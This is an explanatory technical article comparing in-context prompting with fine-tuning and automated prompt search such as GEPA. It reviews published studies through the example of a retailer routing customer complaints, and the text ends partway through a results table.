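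Min and colleagues found that random labels in the prompt's examples work almost as well as correct ones. This holds for small models, but only partly for large ones. They tested GPT-3, but most of their experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. Pan and colleagues found that the advantage of correct labels over random ones grows with larger models and more examples.

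However, learning that "1" means negative is only modest learning, because a model that can already recognise sentiment from its training just has to match two familiar categories to two symbols. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might be running something like gradient descent on the examples, or might be mapping them back to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. The improvement was also smaller on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A stricter test would use a task that the model can't have seen in training, such as one in an artificial language, or in a real language that is absent from its training data and described in a grammar book in the prompt.

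The retailer's problem lies somewhere between these, because its categories are familiar but the boundaries between them aren't. Even with text-only access, it can use a small experiment to find out how much its model learns from the labels. It would keep 50 of the sorted cases for testing, measure accuracy with the other 150 in the prompt, and then repeat the test with the labels of those 150 shuffled. If accuracy hardly falls, the model is relying on its prior knowledge of billing and delivery, and adding more examples is unlikely to help. If accuracy falls a lot on the overlapping cases, the model is using the staff's decisions.

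That test is worth running on each new model, because training affects the balance between recognising tasks and learning from examples. Pan and colleagues used models without instruction training, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, whereas most models sold through APIs have had it. They cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which instruction training strengthened a model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels more than its ability to learn new ones. Such a model might follow written rules well but still apply the ordinary meaning of "billing" when the examples use it differently. Training can also have the opposite effect. Dong and colleagues describe symbol tuning, which replaces labels such as "positive" with words such as "foo" during training, so that the model has to rely on the examples.

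Recognising a task and learning it from examples seem to compete during a model's initial training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the stronger this competition was, the worse models were at using examples. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a single model more than twice as large.

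Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied attention heads, the units that work side by side in each layer of a large language model. By disabling heads and altering the inputs, they confirmed that some heads specialise in recognition and others in learning. The recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the region that represents the task's possible answers, and the learning heads turn it towards the correct answer within that region. This is good evidence that large models do both, though it doesn't show how unfamiliar a task can be before the learning heads fail. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to practical, large-scale models. It applies the same equations to steering, which means altering a model's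 internal state directly instead of changing its prompt.

### What a prompt can change inside the model

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) approaches the question differently, by working out what a prompt can change in the computation of a single attention head.

For the token it is working on, a head gives every token it can see a score sⱼ. It computes the scores from the tokens and from two tables of weights, the query and key matrices. It then turns them into shares of attention that add up to 1:

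aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ)

The head's output is Σ aⱼvⱼ, a weighted average in which vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j.

Now put one extra position, a prefix, in front of the text. Its score adds a term to the bottom of the fraction, which is the same for every token, and leaves the top alone. If the prefix takes a share α of the attention, every other share shrinks by the same factor, and the output becomes

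α·v_prefix + (1 − α)·Σ aⱼvⱼ

For example, suppose a head gives "refund" a weight of 0.7 and "parcel" 0.3 when processing a complaint. A prefix that takes 0.4 of the attention reduces these weights to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The ratio is still 7 to 3, as it would be for any other α. The prefix also adds v_prefix, in an amount that varies between complaints, but v_prefix itself is the same list of numbers every time. A longer prefix adds more such lists and still doesn't change the ratio.

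If the retailer's staff send these cases to delivery, the model may need to attend more to "parcel". Fine-tuning can achieve this by changing the query and key matrices, which changes the scores. The ratio between two shares depends only on the difference between their scores, which here is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If training lowers the score of "refund" by 0.85 and raises that of "parcel" by the same amount, their shares become 0.3 and 0.7 respectively.

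Petrov and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a small transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order. Its attention head attends to the smallest digits first. After they fine-tuned the model on descending order, the head attended to the largest digits first, and the model sorted 2 6 0 1 4 6 3 0 1 2 correctly, starting with 6 6 4 3. When they trained a prefix instead, the head still attended to the zeros, and the model produced 0 0 0 1 3 3 3 3 3, which isn't in descending order and has five 3s where the input had one.

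The trained prefix was a generous test of prompting because training can set its numbers to any value, separately in every layer. A soft prompt is more limited because its numbers enter only at the first layer, and an ordinary text prompt is more limited still because it must consist of real tokens. A text prompt therefore can't do a job that no prefix can do. Developers who use a closed model through an API can normally send only text prompts.

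Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from training but can't teach a completely new one. Their derivation doesn't quite support this for a full-sized model, because it assumes that the prefix hasn't changed the representations of the other tokens. This is true in the first layer, where they confirmed that a prefix left the attention ratios unchanged in LLaMA. But the first layer's output for "parcel" already includes some of v_prefix. The second layer computes its scores from that altered output, so attention to "parcel" can increase relative to "refund". These changes can build up over the dozens of layers in a large model. The small sorting model had only one attention head, and no later layer where the changes could affect the scores.

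*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes do significantly change the attention patterns of large language models, and longer prefixes change them more. Some of this could be the uniform shrinking in the formula, since a longer prefix takes more attention away from the text. But the prefixes still performed badly, so the paper concludes that they must have some other weakness. One possibility is that the same few numbers have to both attract attention and carry the useful content. Petrov and colleagues had suggested the same conflict to explain why long prefixes use so little of their theoretical freedom.

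*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) finds a related limit for a transformer with one layer and fixed weights. It constructs two training examples that share a token and shows that no soft prompt can make the model produce both required outputs at that token. Like the derivation above, this proof doesn't settle what happens in a deep model.

### A suitable prompt may exist and still be out of reach

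Other theorems appear to contradict all this. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. A computable function is anything that a computer program can work out, given enough time and memory.

The proof by Qiu and colleagues treats the prompt as a program. They define a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, and two conditional jumps. Any computable function can be written as a program for this machine, and that program goes into the prompt. They build a transformer whose weights make it carry out such programs one instruction at a time, writing down each step before it gives the answer. The written steps are essential because, without them, transformers can't even tell whether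 a string contains an odd number of ones.

The transformer in this proof is made for the purpose. It uses exact arithmetic, and its attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring token instead of being spread over several. Written out, the theorem says

there is a θ such that, for every function f, there is a prompt u that makes the model compute f

The retailer, however, has to use whatever θ Google or Anthropic has trained, and it needs a prompt that makes that model compute one particular f, its staff's way of sorting. Qiu and colleagues show that a transformer can act like a computer's processor, which can run any program, but they leave open whether training on text produces such a transformer.

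Similar results cover soft prompts, which are made of numbers. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof that prefixes can make a transformer approximate any continuous function with just one attention head, as long as the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of attention with random, untrained weights can approximate a very broad class of smooth functions if it gets the right soft prompt. The prompt in effect stores the function as a set of reference points, and the network does little more than average them. A random network is useless as a language model, so this kind of flexibility can't be what makes a pretrained model good at following examples. Soft prompts also can't be sent through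 an API that accepts only text.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study text prompts for a transformer with fixed weights, which is the developer's situation. They include later work by Petrov and others (2024) among the universality results that depend on specially designed transformers. They prove that no transformer can solve every possible task through text prompts. For some sets of questions, whatever the transformer's weights, at least one assignment of answers has no adequate prompt of reasonable length.

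There are 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, ways to assign 200 complaints to five queues. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of LLaMA's, a prompt needs at least 32 tokens before there are as many possible prompts as assignments. The retailer's examples take up 20,000 tokens, so there are more than enough possible prompts. The harder requirement is that the model's weights turn those prompts into the right answers.

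Even when a good prompt exists, there may be no efficient way to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer has a prompt that solves a given task is NP-complete, even for a task with one question and one answer. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running it on the test cases, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Trying every prompt is impractical, since there are about 10²²⁵ possible prompts of just 50 tokens. However, the proof concerns the worst case. They build a transformer and a task that encode a hard logic puzzle, so that finding the prompt means solving the puzzle. Real tasks are often much easier, and a person can write a decent prompt for sorting complaints in a few minutes.

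Yu and colleagues' theory also predicts that prompts much shorter than the task usually add little, and that with much longer prompts the model tends to give the same answer to every question that has the same length and last token. This would be a problem for 20,000 tokens of examples in front of a 100-token complaint, but commercial models may avoid it because providers train them to use long contexts. The paper supports the theory with only small experiments. Its bound on generalisation is more useful in practice. The number of test cases should exceed the prompt's length in tokens if the prompt's score on them is to be a reliable guide to new cases. If the retailer tries thousands of wordings and keeps the one that best fits its 200 complaints, a 40-token instruction is therefore a safer choice than a 400-token one.

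*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian account to the question of which tasks a prompt can handle. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence that narrows them down. From this it derives conditions under which the best possible prompt makes the model perform optimally, and others under which only changing the weights can do so. The experiments, on transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network), served mainly to illustrate the theory. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) gives an informal version of the necessary condition, which is that the new task must be similar enough to the pretraining tasks for the weights to already contain the circuits it needs.

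Developers can't check this condition directly. Providers rarely publish their training data, and Xie and colleagues note that even with access to a large dataset, it is hard to tell whether it contains a given task. Sorting complaints is almost certainly close enough to tasks in the models' training data, but for the staff's treatment of late refunds, the retailer has to compare the two methods on its own cases.

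## How prompting and fine-tuning compare on the same data

Most early comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning were unfair to one of the two methods. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* and found that several studies that favoured fine-tuning used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods. Some that favoured prompting had barely trained their fine-tuned models. One stopped after a single pass through the data, and another after two to five.

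### A small trained model against a large prompted one

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, an open model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples of each new task. They left T0's weights unchanged and trained a small set of multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the network. The tuned model reached 72.4% accuracy across nine datasets, while GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, reached 66.6% with examples in its prompt. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, the tuned model scored 75.8% and GPT-3 62.7%, against a human baseline of 73.5%.

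However, T0 scored 66.9% on the nine datasets with no examples, slightly more than GPT-3 scored with them. Its developers had already fine-tuned it on many other tasks, so it started ahead of GPT-3 despite being smaller. Fine-tuning it on the examples added 5.5 points. When Liu and colleagues put examples in T0's prompt instead, it did worse than with none. Fine-tuning was clearly the better method for T0, but T0's earlier training had prepared it to answer without examples, so it was an unusually poor candidate for prompting with them.

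Comparing models of unequal size can also make prompting look better. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study by Si and others that compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is 500 times smaller. GPT-3 did much better on unfamiliar cases. That conclusion is fair for those two models, but it helped create a general belief that fine-tuned models generalise badly.

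### Sixteen examples and one family of models

Mosbach and colleagues ran both methods on the same seven models from Meta's OPT series, which range from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each method the same 16 examples and repeated every test with ten different sets of examples. Most of their results come from a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A model can often get this right by answering yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. They tested out-of-distribution performance on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The driver phoned the customer" doesn't imply "The customer phoned the driver".

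Their results depend heavily on which models are compared. After learning from a dataset called RTE, the prompted model with 30 billion weights scored 11 points higher on HANS than the fine-tuned model with 125 million. When both methods used the 30-billion-weight model, prompting led by only 2 points. Fine-tuning led by 11 points at 13 billion weights and by 12 at 6.7 billion. With a second training dataset, MNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion and 8 at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion.

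Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting even on the largest model, but this depends on which checkpoint, or version of the model saved during training, they count. The figures above use the checkpoint that did best on in-distribution cases. Fine-tuning looks better with the checkpoint that does best on HANS itself, but a developer can't identify that one without some out-of-distribution cases to test on. Not many are needed. In one experiment, scores on 50 randomly chosen cases had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. If the retailer is about to start selling furniture, it would be worth having staff sort 50 furniture complaints before choosing a checkpoint.

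Both methods were also unreliable. The prompted 30-billion model generalised well from MNLI in only four of its ten runs, which differed only in the examples it got, so a single run could have led to almost any conclusion. A third dataset, on recognising paraphrases, was too hard for most of the models under either method. The results held up on a second family of models, Pythia, where fine-tuning did significantly better on HANS at most sizes.

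OPT's context window holds 2,048 tokens, and 32 examples from RTE exceed it. So this experiment compares the methods fairly at 16 examples but can't show what happens at 200. Fine-tuning continued to improve with up to 128 examples, more than the prompt could hold.

### The reversal curse

In the tests so far, the new cases have the same form as the examples. A developer may also want a model to draw conclusions from what it has learned. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, so that it couldn't already know the answers.

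They began with the reversal curse, a failure that Berglund and others had described earlier. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the statement that B's mother is A, the model often can't say who A's son is. The reason is easiest to see from the training objective. Take the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Training on it raises

p(*A Journey Through Time* | Daphne Barrington)

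because the title comes after the name. A user who asks who directed the film needs the model to have a high value for

p(Daphne Barrington | *A Journey Through Time*)

and nothing in the training has directly raised that. When the sentence is in the prompt, its order matters much less. The model can find the title in the text and copy the name beside it.

The test used 3,600 one-sentence examples about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. For a second group, the examples included both orders, to give the model evidence that such sentences can be reversed. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the model descriptions from the first group and measured which of four names it assigned the highest probability. The model was nearly always right with all 3,600 examples in the prompt, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning on the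 same examples.

Random guessing would get a quarter of these questions right, and Gemini did about that well before training. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it failed to make the needed inference and had also learned to prefer names that appeared at the end of training sentences, where the correct names never appeared.

Prompting's lead was smaller in a second reversal test, which used statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked the model whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words were the cause. When they replaced the names in the earlier celebrity test with nonsense, prompting did much worse than before. A model seems to use a long prompt less well when the words are unfamiliar, which matters for any company whose documents are full of product codes.

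### Chains of inference

Syllogisms combine two facts, whereas a reversal uses one. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 69 training examples of syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model then had to choose between six statements about troff and yomp, of which "All troff are yomp" is correct in this example. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and prompting did far better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have beaten chance because some syllogisms can be solved by association, since a model that has often seen troff near glon and glon near yomp will tend to connect troff with yomp. But association gives the wrong answer for most forms of syllogism.

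The largest test was more like a company's body of knowledge. It used a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, but replaced every noun, verb and adjective with an invented word, so "Dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles, which gave the fine-tuned model several chances to learn many of them. The prompt contained only an eighth of the articles, because the model started to confuse things in longer contexts. Even so, prompting did slightly better than fine-tuning on rephrased facts and clearly better on reversals and syllogisms.

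Fine-tuning had some success with reversals here, though it had failed at them with the celebrities. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another way to work out that eagles are birds. Isolated facts don't provide this extra help, so the reversal curse is probably less severe for a connected subject than for a list of unrelated names.

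Prompting had almost no advantage over fine-tuning on the hardest questions, which Lampinen and colleagues call category holdouts. In a real-world equivalent, the articles would say nothing about herons except that they are birds, and the model would have to infer that herons have wings. Ordinary syllogism questions require the same kind of inference, but there the model could get help from other facts about the same category. Prompting lost most of its advantage without those facts, so some of its success elsewhere may have come from related clues instead of the chain of reasoning.

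### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can draw a conclusion from its prompt but not from its weights, one remedy is to have it draw the conclusion from a prompt first and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, they gave the model a single sentence and asked it to write rephrasings and reversals. In the other, they put the whole dataset in the prompt, picked out one document and asked for everything that followed from combining it with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original training data and the output together.

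This augmented fine-tuning removed the reversal curse almost completely, with results similar to prompting on the celebrity test and often better than prompting on the 110 categories. The added reversals and syllogisms contained no new information, since they all followed from the original facts, but they let the model learn directly from sentences what it would otherwise have had to work out.

It also helped to split the augmented articles into single sentences before training. When an article states a fact twice in different words, the model can predict the second version from the first, so the loss on the second is already low and training changes little. As separate examples, both versions teach the model something. (Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made results worse.)

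The method resembles *Prompt Baking*, which also trains a model on what it does with a prompt, but here the student can do better than the prompted model. This is plausible because the model works through the documents one at a time in advance, whereas a prompted model has to find the relevant facts among hundreds of articles when asked a question. A developer could do the same on any API that offers supervised fine-tuning. The risk is that the model will draw some wrong conclusions, and training will make those permanent too.

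All the main results come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they may not carry over to other models. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the category test on a smaller version, Flash-8B, where prompting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some questions, including the syllogisms. Augmented fine-tuning worked well on both models.

### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with a different kind of task. They tested 18 open-weight models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on strings of symbols generated by invented grammars. The models saw 1 to 1,024 strings, with no instructions, and had to learn which strings belong to the language.

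The main grammar builds every string in layers from short blocks of digits. One kind of block is either 9 8 7 or 8 7, another is 3 1 or 1 2 3, and a third is 6 5 or 6 4 5. Higher rules set the order of the blocks. One rule allows the first, second and third kinds in that order, so 8 7 1 2 3 6 5 is a legal piece of a string. Further rules combine such pieces into strings that average about 50 tokens. The model isn't told these rules, and the grammar couldn't have been in its training data.

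Ghosh and colleagues made an incorrect version of each test string with a single edit, then measured how well a model's probabilities separated correct strings from incorrect ones. The measure is called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared the two kinds of string because, as a model saw more examples, it gave more probability to slightly wrong strings as well as to correct ones. AUC also allows a fairer comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, since a prompt can raise or lower a model's probabilities for all strings without teaching it the grammar.

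Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, and larger models did no better than small ones. Prompting results varied far more between models. With 32 strings in the prompt, Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78 and Llama 2 models 0.77, but Llama 3 models averaged only 0.59. The older Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral's 7B model did better than its 12B model. Prompting came close to fine-tuning on three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B).

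Ghosh and colleagues also kept the grammar fixed and replaced the digits with Latin letters or with tokens that models rarely see in training. Changing the symbols affected prompting more than changing the grammar did, and prompting did worst with the rare tokens. Fine-tuning handled all three vocabularies. This agrees with the results for nonsense celebrity names. The likely reason is that fine-tuning can change how the model represents an unfamiliar token, while prompting relies on what the model learned about that token in training.

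The out-of-distribution test changed between one and five rules of the grammar. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well. Both recognised the language with one changed rule and did badly on the four with more changes. This is weak evidence that the two methods generalise equally. The examples contained no information about which rules would change, so neither method could have learned the new languages, and both would have failed even if one generalises better than the other.

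Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary English, using MNLI, one of the datasets from the 2023 comparison. The test sentence pairs came both from the genres the models had learned from and from other genres, and fine-tuning did better on both. The researchers are suspicious of this result because Qwen 2.5 7B did so much better than the other models that it may have seen MNLI in training, and because a new genre may not be a very different task. But when the retailer starts selling furniture, the change it faces is more like a change of genre than a change of grammar.

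### Conclusions from facts and patterns from samples

These two studies can both be right because they asked the models to do different things. In most of the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, the data states a fact and the question asks what follows from it. The answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to find one or two sentences and combine them. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, no string states a rule. The model has to estimate the rules from regularities across hundreds of samples, which gradient descent on a training set is good at.

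This gives the retailer a further reason to keep its returns policy in the prompt, since customers' questions will present the facts in every order. Fine-tuning has a better chance with the way staff sort complaints, because that is a pattern that runs through 200 samples.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative, and gave the model worked examples without stating the rules. The model had to learn the pattern from samples, yet prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were only a few examples. More examples barely changed the results of prompting, while fine-tuning steadily improved. So the number of examples also matters, and the choice of model may too. Gemini 1.5 Flash is better at using its context than its 8-billion-parameter version, and most of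 the models in the grammar study were no larger than that version.

### From dozens of examples to thousands

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a theory of how the number of examples should affect the comparison. It treats the prompt and the weights as two memories for the same data, where all the examples and the new case come independently from one task. A prompted model can gain at most

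I(Q; D_w) + KL₀

where the first term is the information that the examples in the window carry about the task, and the second is what the model can gain by correcting its mistaken starting assumptions. If all the examples fit in the window, no method can beat this limit. Fine-tuning may still win in practice, but its lead then shows that the prompted model is failing to use what it has read. If the examples don't fit, fine-tuning can also win simply by having seen more data.

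Fine-tuning is also limited by how much the trained weights can store. Neither limit is a problem for the retailer. Its 200 complaints fit easily in a modern context window, and 200 choices between five queues carry at most 464 bits, while an adapter with 65,536 16-bit numbers can hold about a million. If fine-tuning sorts the complaints better, it must be because the model doesn't use the prompt well. The theory doesn't apply to reversals, where the question comes from a different distribution than the examples.

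Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested many-shot prompting on tasks much like the retailer's. In their five classification datasets, the model must sort short questions and requests into between 6 and 151 categories. One dataset, Banking-77, contains messages from bank customers, with labels such as "lost or stolen card". For a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token context window, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 37 points on average and by as much as 51. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, report that work by Agarwal and others also shows clear benefits from many examples in tasks such as translation and summarisation.

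Bertsch and colleagues then fine-tuned the standard Llama 2 7B on the same data. With fairly few examples, prompting usually beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up even with more. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the prompt. On the dataset with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting at the same number of examples. Each test used only 250 cases, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

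This is a better result for prompting than the one with invented grammars, even though both tasks involve learning from samples. One explanation, from Ghosh and colleagues, is that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its general understanding of language, which helps with customer messages but not with strings of digits. A good part of the result probably also comes from the model recognizing the task from its labels. A prompted model knows roughly what "lost or stolen card" means before it sees an example, and with 151 categories and 1,000 examples it gets only six or seven examples of each. The retailer can expect less help from task recognition, because its five queues have about 40 examples each and names that don't settle the difficult cases.

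In the same experiments, choosing the most similar examples for each new message raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. The retailer could therefore paste in all 200 complaints and reuse the same prompt every time, instead of building a search system. It should shuffle the complaints first, because accuracy fell by 25.7 points when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label. Random reordering mattered less in long prompts than in short ones.

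The researchers also tried to find out why more examples help. They restricted the model's attention so that each example could attend to only a few of its neighbours, while the new message could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model mostly looks up similar examples rather than combining all of them into a general rule. If so, the retailer's prompt should work well for a complaint that resembles an old one, and less well for a new combination of problems.

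### Where more examples stop helping

Stronger models seem to need fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from the dataset with 151 categories, and accuracy levelled off early. Part of the early gain came from learning which labels were valid, which a list could have supplied. They ran each setting only once. They also had no fine-tuned version of either model, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would have improved accuracy further.

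Extra examples may help more when the material is harder. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 image datasets, including medical scans and satellite pictures. Prompts with up to almost 2,000 examples did better than prompts with fewer than 100 on every dataset. On many of them, Gemini was still improving at the largest number of examples tested, and each doubling added roughly the same amount. This compares long prompts with short ones, so it doesn't show how either would do against fine-tuning.

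A model with a large context window may not be able to use all of it. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the point at which a prompted model predicts new strings as well as strings already in its prompt, since it then has little to gain from more examples. Most of their models reached this point, but Llama 2 and OPT filled their windows first. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have windows of 128,000 tokens, stopped improving well before the window was full and got worse near the end.

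### Examples that teach a style

A chatbot developer may care less about a correct label than about how the answer reads. Zhao and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which examples in the prompt have to turn a base model (one trained only to continue text) into a helpful assistant. They used a prompt called URIAL, which contains three carefully written questions and answers. They scored the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

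With three examples in its prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B did surprisingly well on first questions, scoring 7.7 against 9.0 for the version that Meta had fine-tuned into an assistant. The gap was wider on follow-ups, at 5.1 against 8.5. But Meta had used far more than three examples, and the three in the prompt account for only part of the base model's score. With the same low-randomness settings, a base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.6 with no examples and 7.0 with all three.

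Adding more good examples to the prompt raised scores, but the gains stopped somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, in amounts from 3 to 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions when there were few examples. Fine-tuning made better use of larger sets and did clearly better on follow-up questions, where the prompted models scored even lower than base models given no examples.

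Zhao and colleagues think the prompted models copy the style of the examples too closely. All the examples were single exchanges, so they didn't show how to handle a follow-up. When the prompt's examples included a follow-up, Llama 3.1 8B's score on second questions rose from 5.3 to 6.4. So at least part of this weakness came from the choice of examples and would be easy for a developer to fix.

Wrong answers in the prompt hurt performance much more here than random labels do in classification. Zhao and colleagues kept six good answers in the prompt but moved each one to the next question. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.8 to 2.1, far below the 6.3 it scored with no examples. In classification, a model can recognise the task as long as the labels come from the right list. A free-text answer also shows how an answer should relate to its question, so the shuffled prompt taught the model to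 ignore the question.

Models sold through APIs have usually had this training already, but the result still matters to developers who fine-tune for a consistent character. A few examples in the prompt may set the tone of the first reply as well as training does, but to replace fine-tuning, prompting must also keep that tone for the rest of the conversation.

### The gap in the evidence on current models

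The matched comparisons above all use models from 2024 or earlier, and apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, most are small enough for a university to train. Newer models are better at using long contexts, which should help prompting, but better base models may also gain more from training. Nobody can tell from the older results which effect is larger.

*OraclePhys* (2026) includes a recent frontier model, though not in a matched test. Models read a description of a building's structure and predict how the building behaves, including which storey is critical. Claude Opus 4.8 found the critical storey in half of the harder cases, and overall did about as well as a formula that takes 30 lines of code. With 32 worked examples in its prompt, it still did no better than the formula. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 4,000 examples scored 0.30 higher.

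The small model's win over Opus is impressive because Opus is presumably much larger, but the small model had over 100 times as many examples. A specialised network that reads the building data directly and isn't a language model matched the small model on the harder tests after training on the same kind of data. This suggests that the thousands of examples made the difference. Opus might have learned much more from a prompt with 1,000 of them. Outsiders apparently can't run the reverse test by fine-tuning Opus on 32 examples.

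Google's tunable Flash models allow a matched test. The retailer could use 150 complaints both as a prompt and as training data for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other 50 as test cases. One test may not show which method is better. Suppose the fine-tuned version correctly sorts seven complaints that the prompted version gets wrong, and the reverse happens with three. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Running the test four times, with a different 50 complaints held back each time, would let the retailer use all 200 as test cases, but would require four tuning jobs.

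## Improving a closed model by prompt search or a trained helper

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still use its mistakes to improve the text it reads. The retailer could run an instruction on its sorted complaints, look at the ones that went to the wrong queue, reword the instruction and try again. Prompt optimisation automates this. It leaves θ alone and searches for the instruction u with the highest average score

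(1/n) · Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ comes from p(y | u, xᵢ; θ)

Text-only access is enough for prompt search because the search program only has to send text, read the answers and score them. The leading methods have a language model read about the failures and suggest which prompts to try next.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, short for Genetic-Pareto, that many later studies use or include as a comparison. Suppose the retailer keeps 50 complaints for a final test, gives GEPA 100 to learn from and another 50 for choosing between prompts, and starts with the instruction "Choose the right queue for this complaint."

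GEPA runs this prompt on three of the 100 complaints. It records everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, along with a score and any written feedback from the retailer's scoring program. For a wrong answer, the feedback might be "Staff chose delivery because the parcel never arrived." A language model then reads the prompt and the records, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. The new prompt might add that a late refund belongs to delivery if the parcel is missing. GEPA tries it on the same three complaints and drops it if the score doesn't improve. If the score improves, GEPA runs the prompt on all 50 selection complaints and adds it to a pool of candidates.

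The next round starts from a prompt in this pool, though not always the one with the best average. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one selection case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case and better on one or more. Suppose prompt A gets cases 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets 1 and 2, and C gets only case 4. GEPA drops B, because A solves both of those cases and case 3 as well. It keeps C, which solves a case that A gets wrong, and picks A three times as often as C for the next revision. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection cases.

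If GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average, it would never revise C. Agrawal and colleagues tested that simpler rule on four tasks, and it gained 6 points on average, compared with 12 for GEPA's own rule.

The resulting prompts are detailed. One test system answers questions that need several Wikipedia articles, and has to write a second search query after reading a summary of what the first search found. Its original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is a page long. It includes an instruction to search for what the first search missed, and an example in which the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region. The model could surely write a search query already, but the original prompt didn't explain what this system needed from one.

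### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores within the group. An answer with score r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of five answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training then changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely.

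Both methods started from the same open-weight model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on every task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores on the test questions were:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
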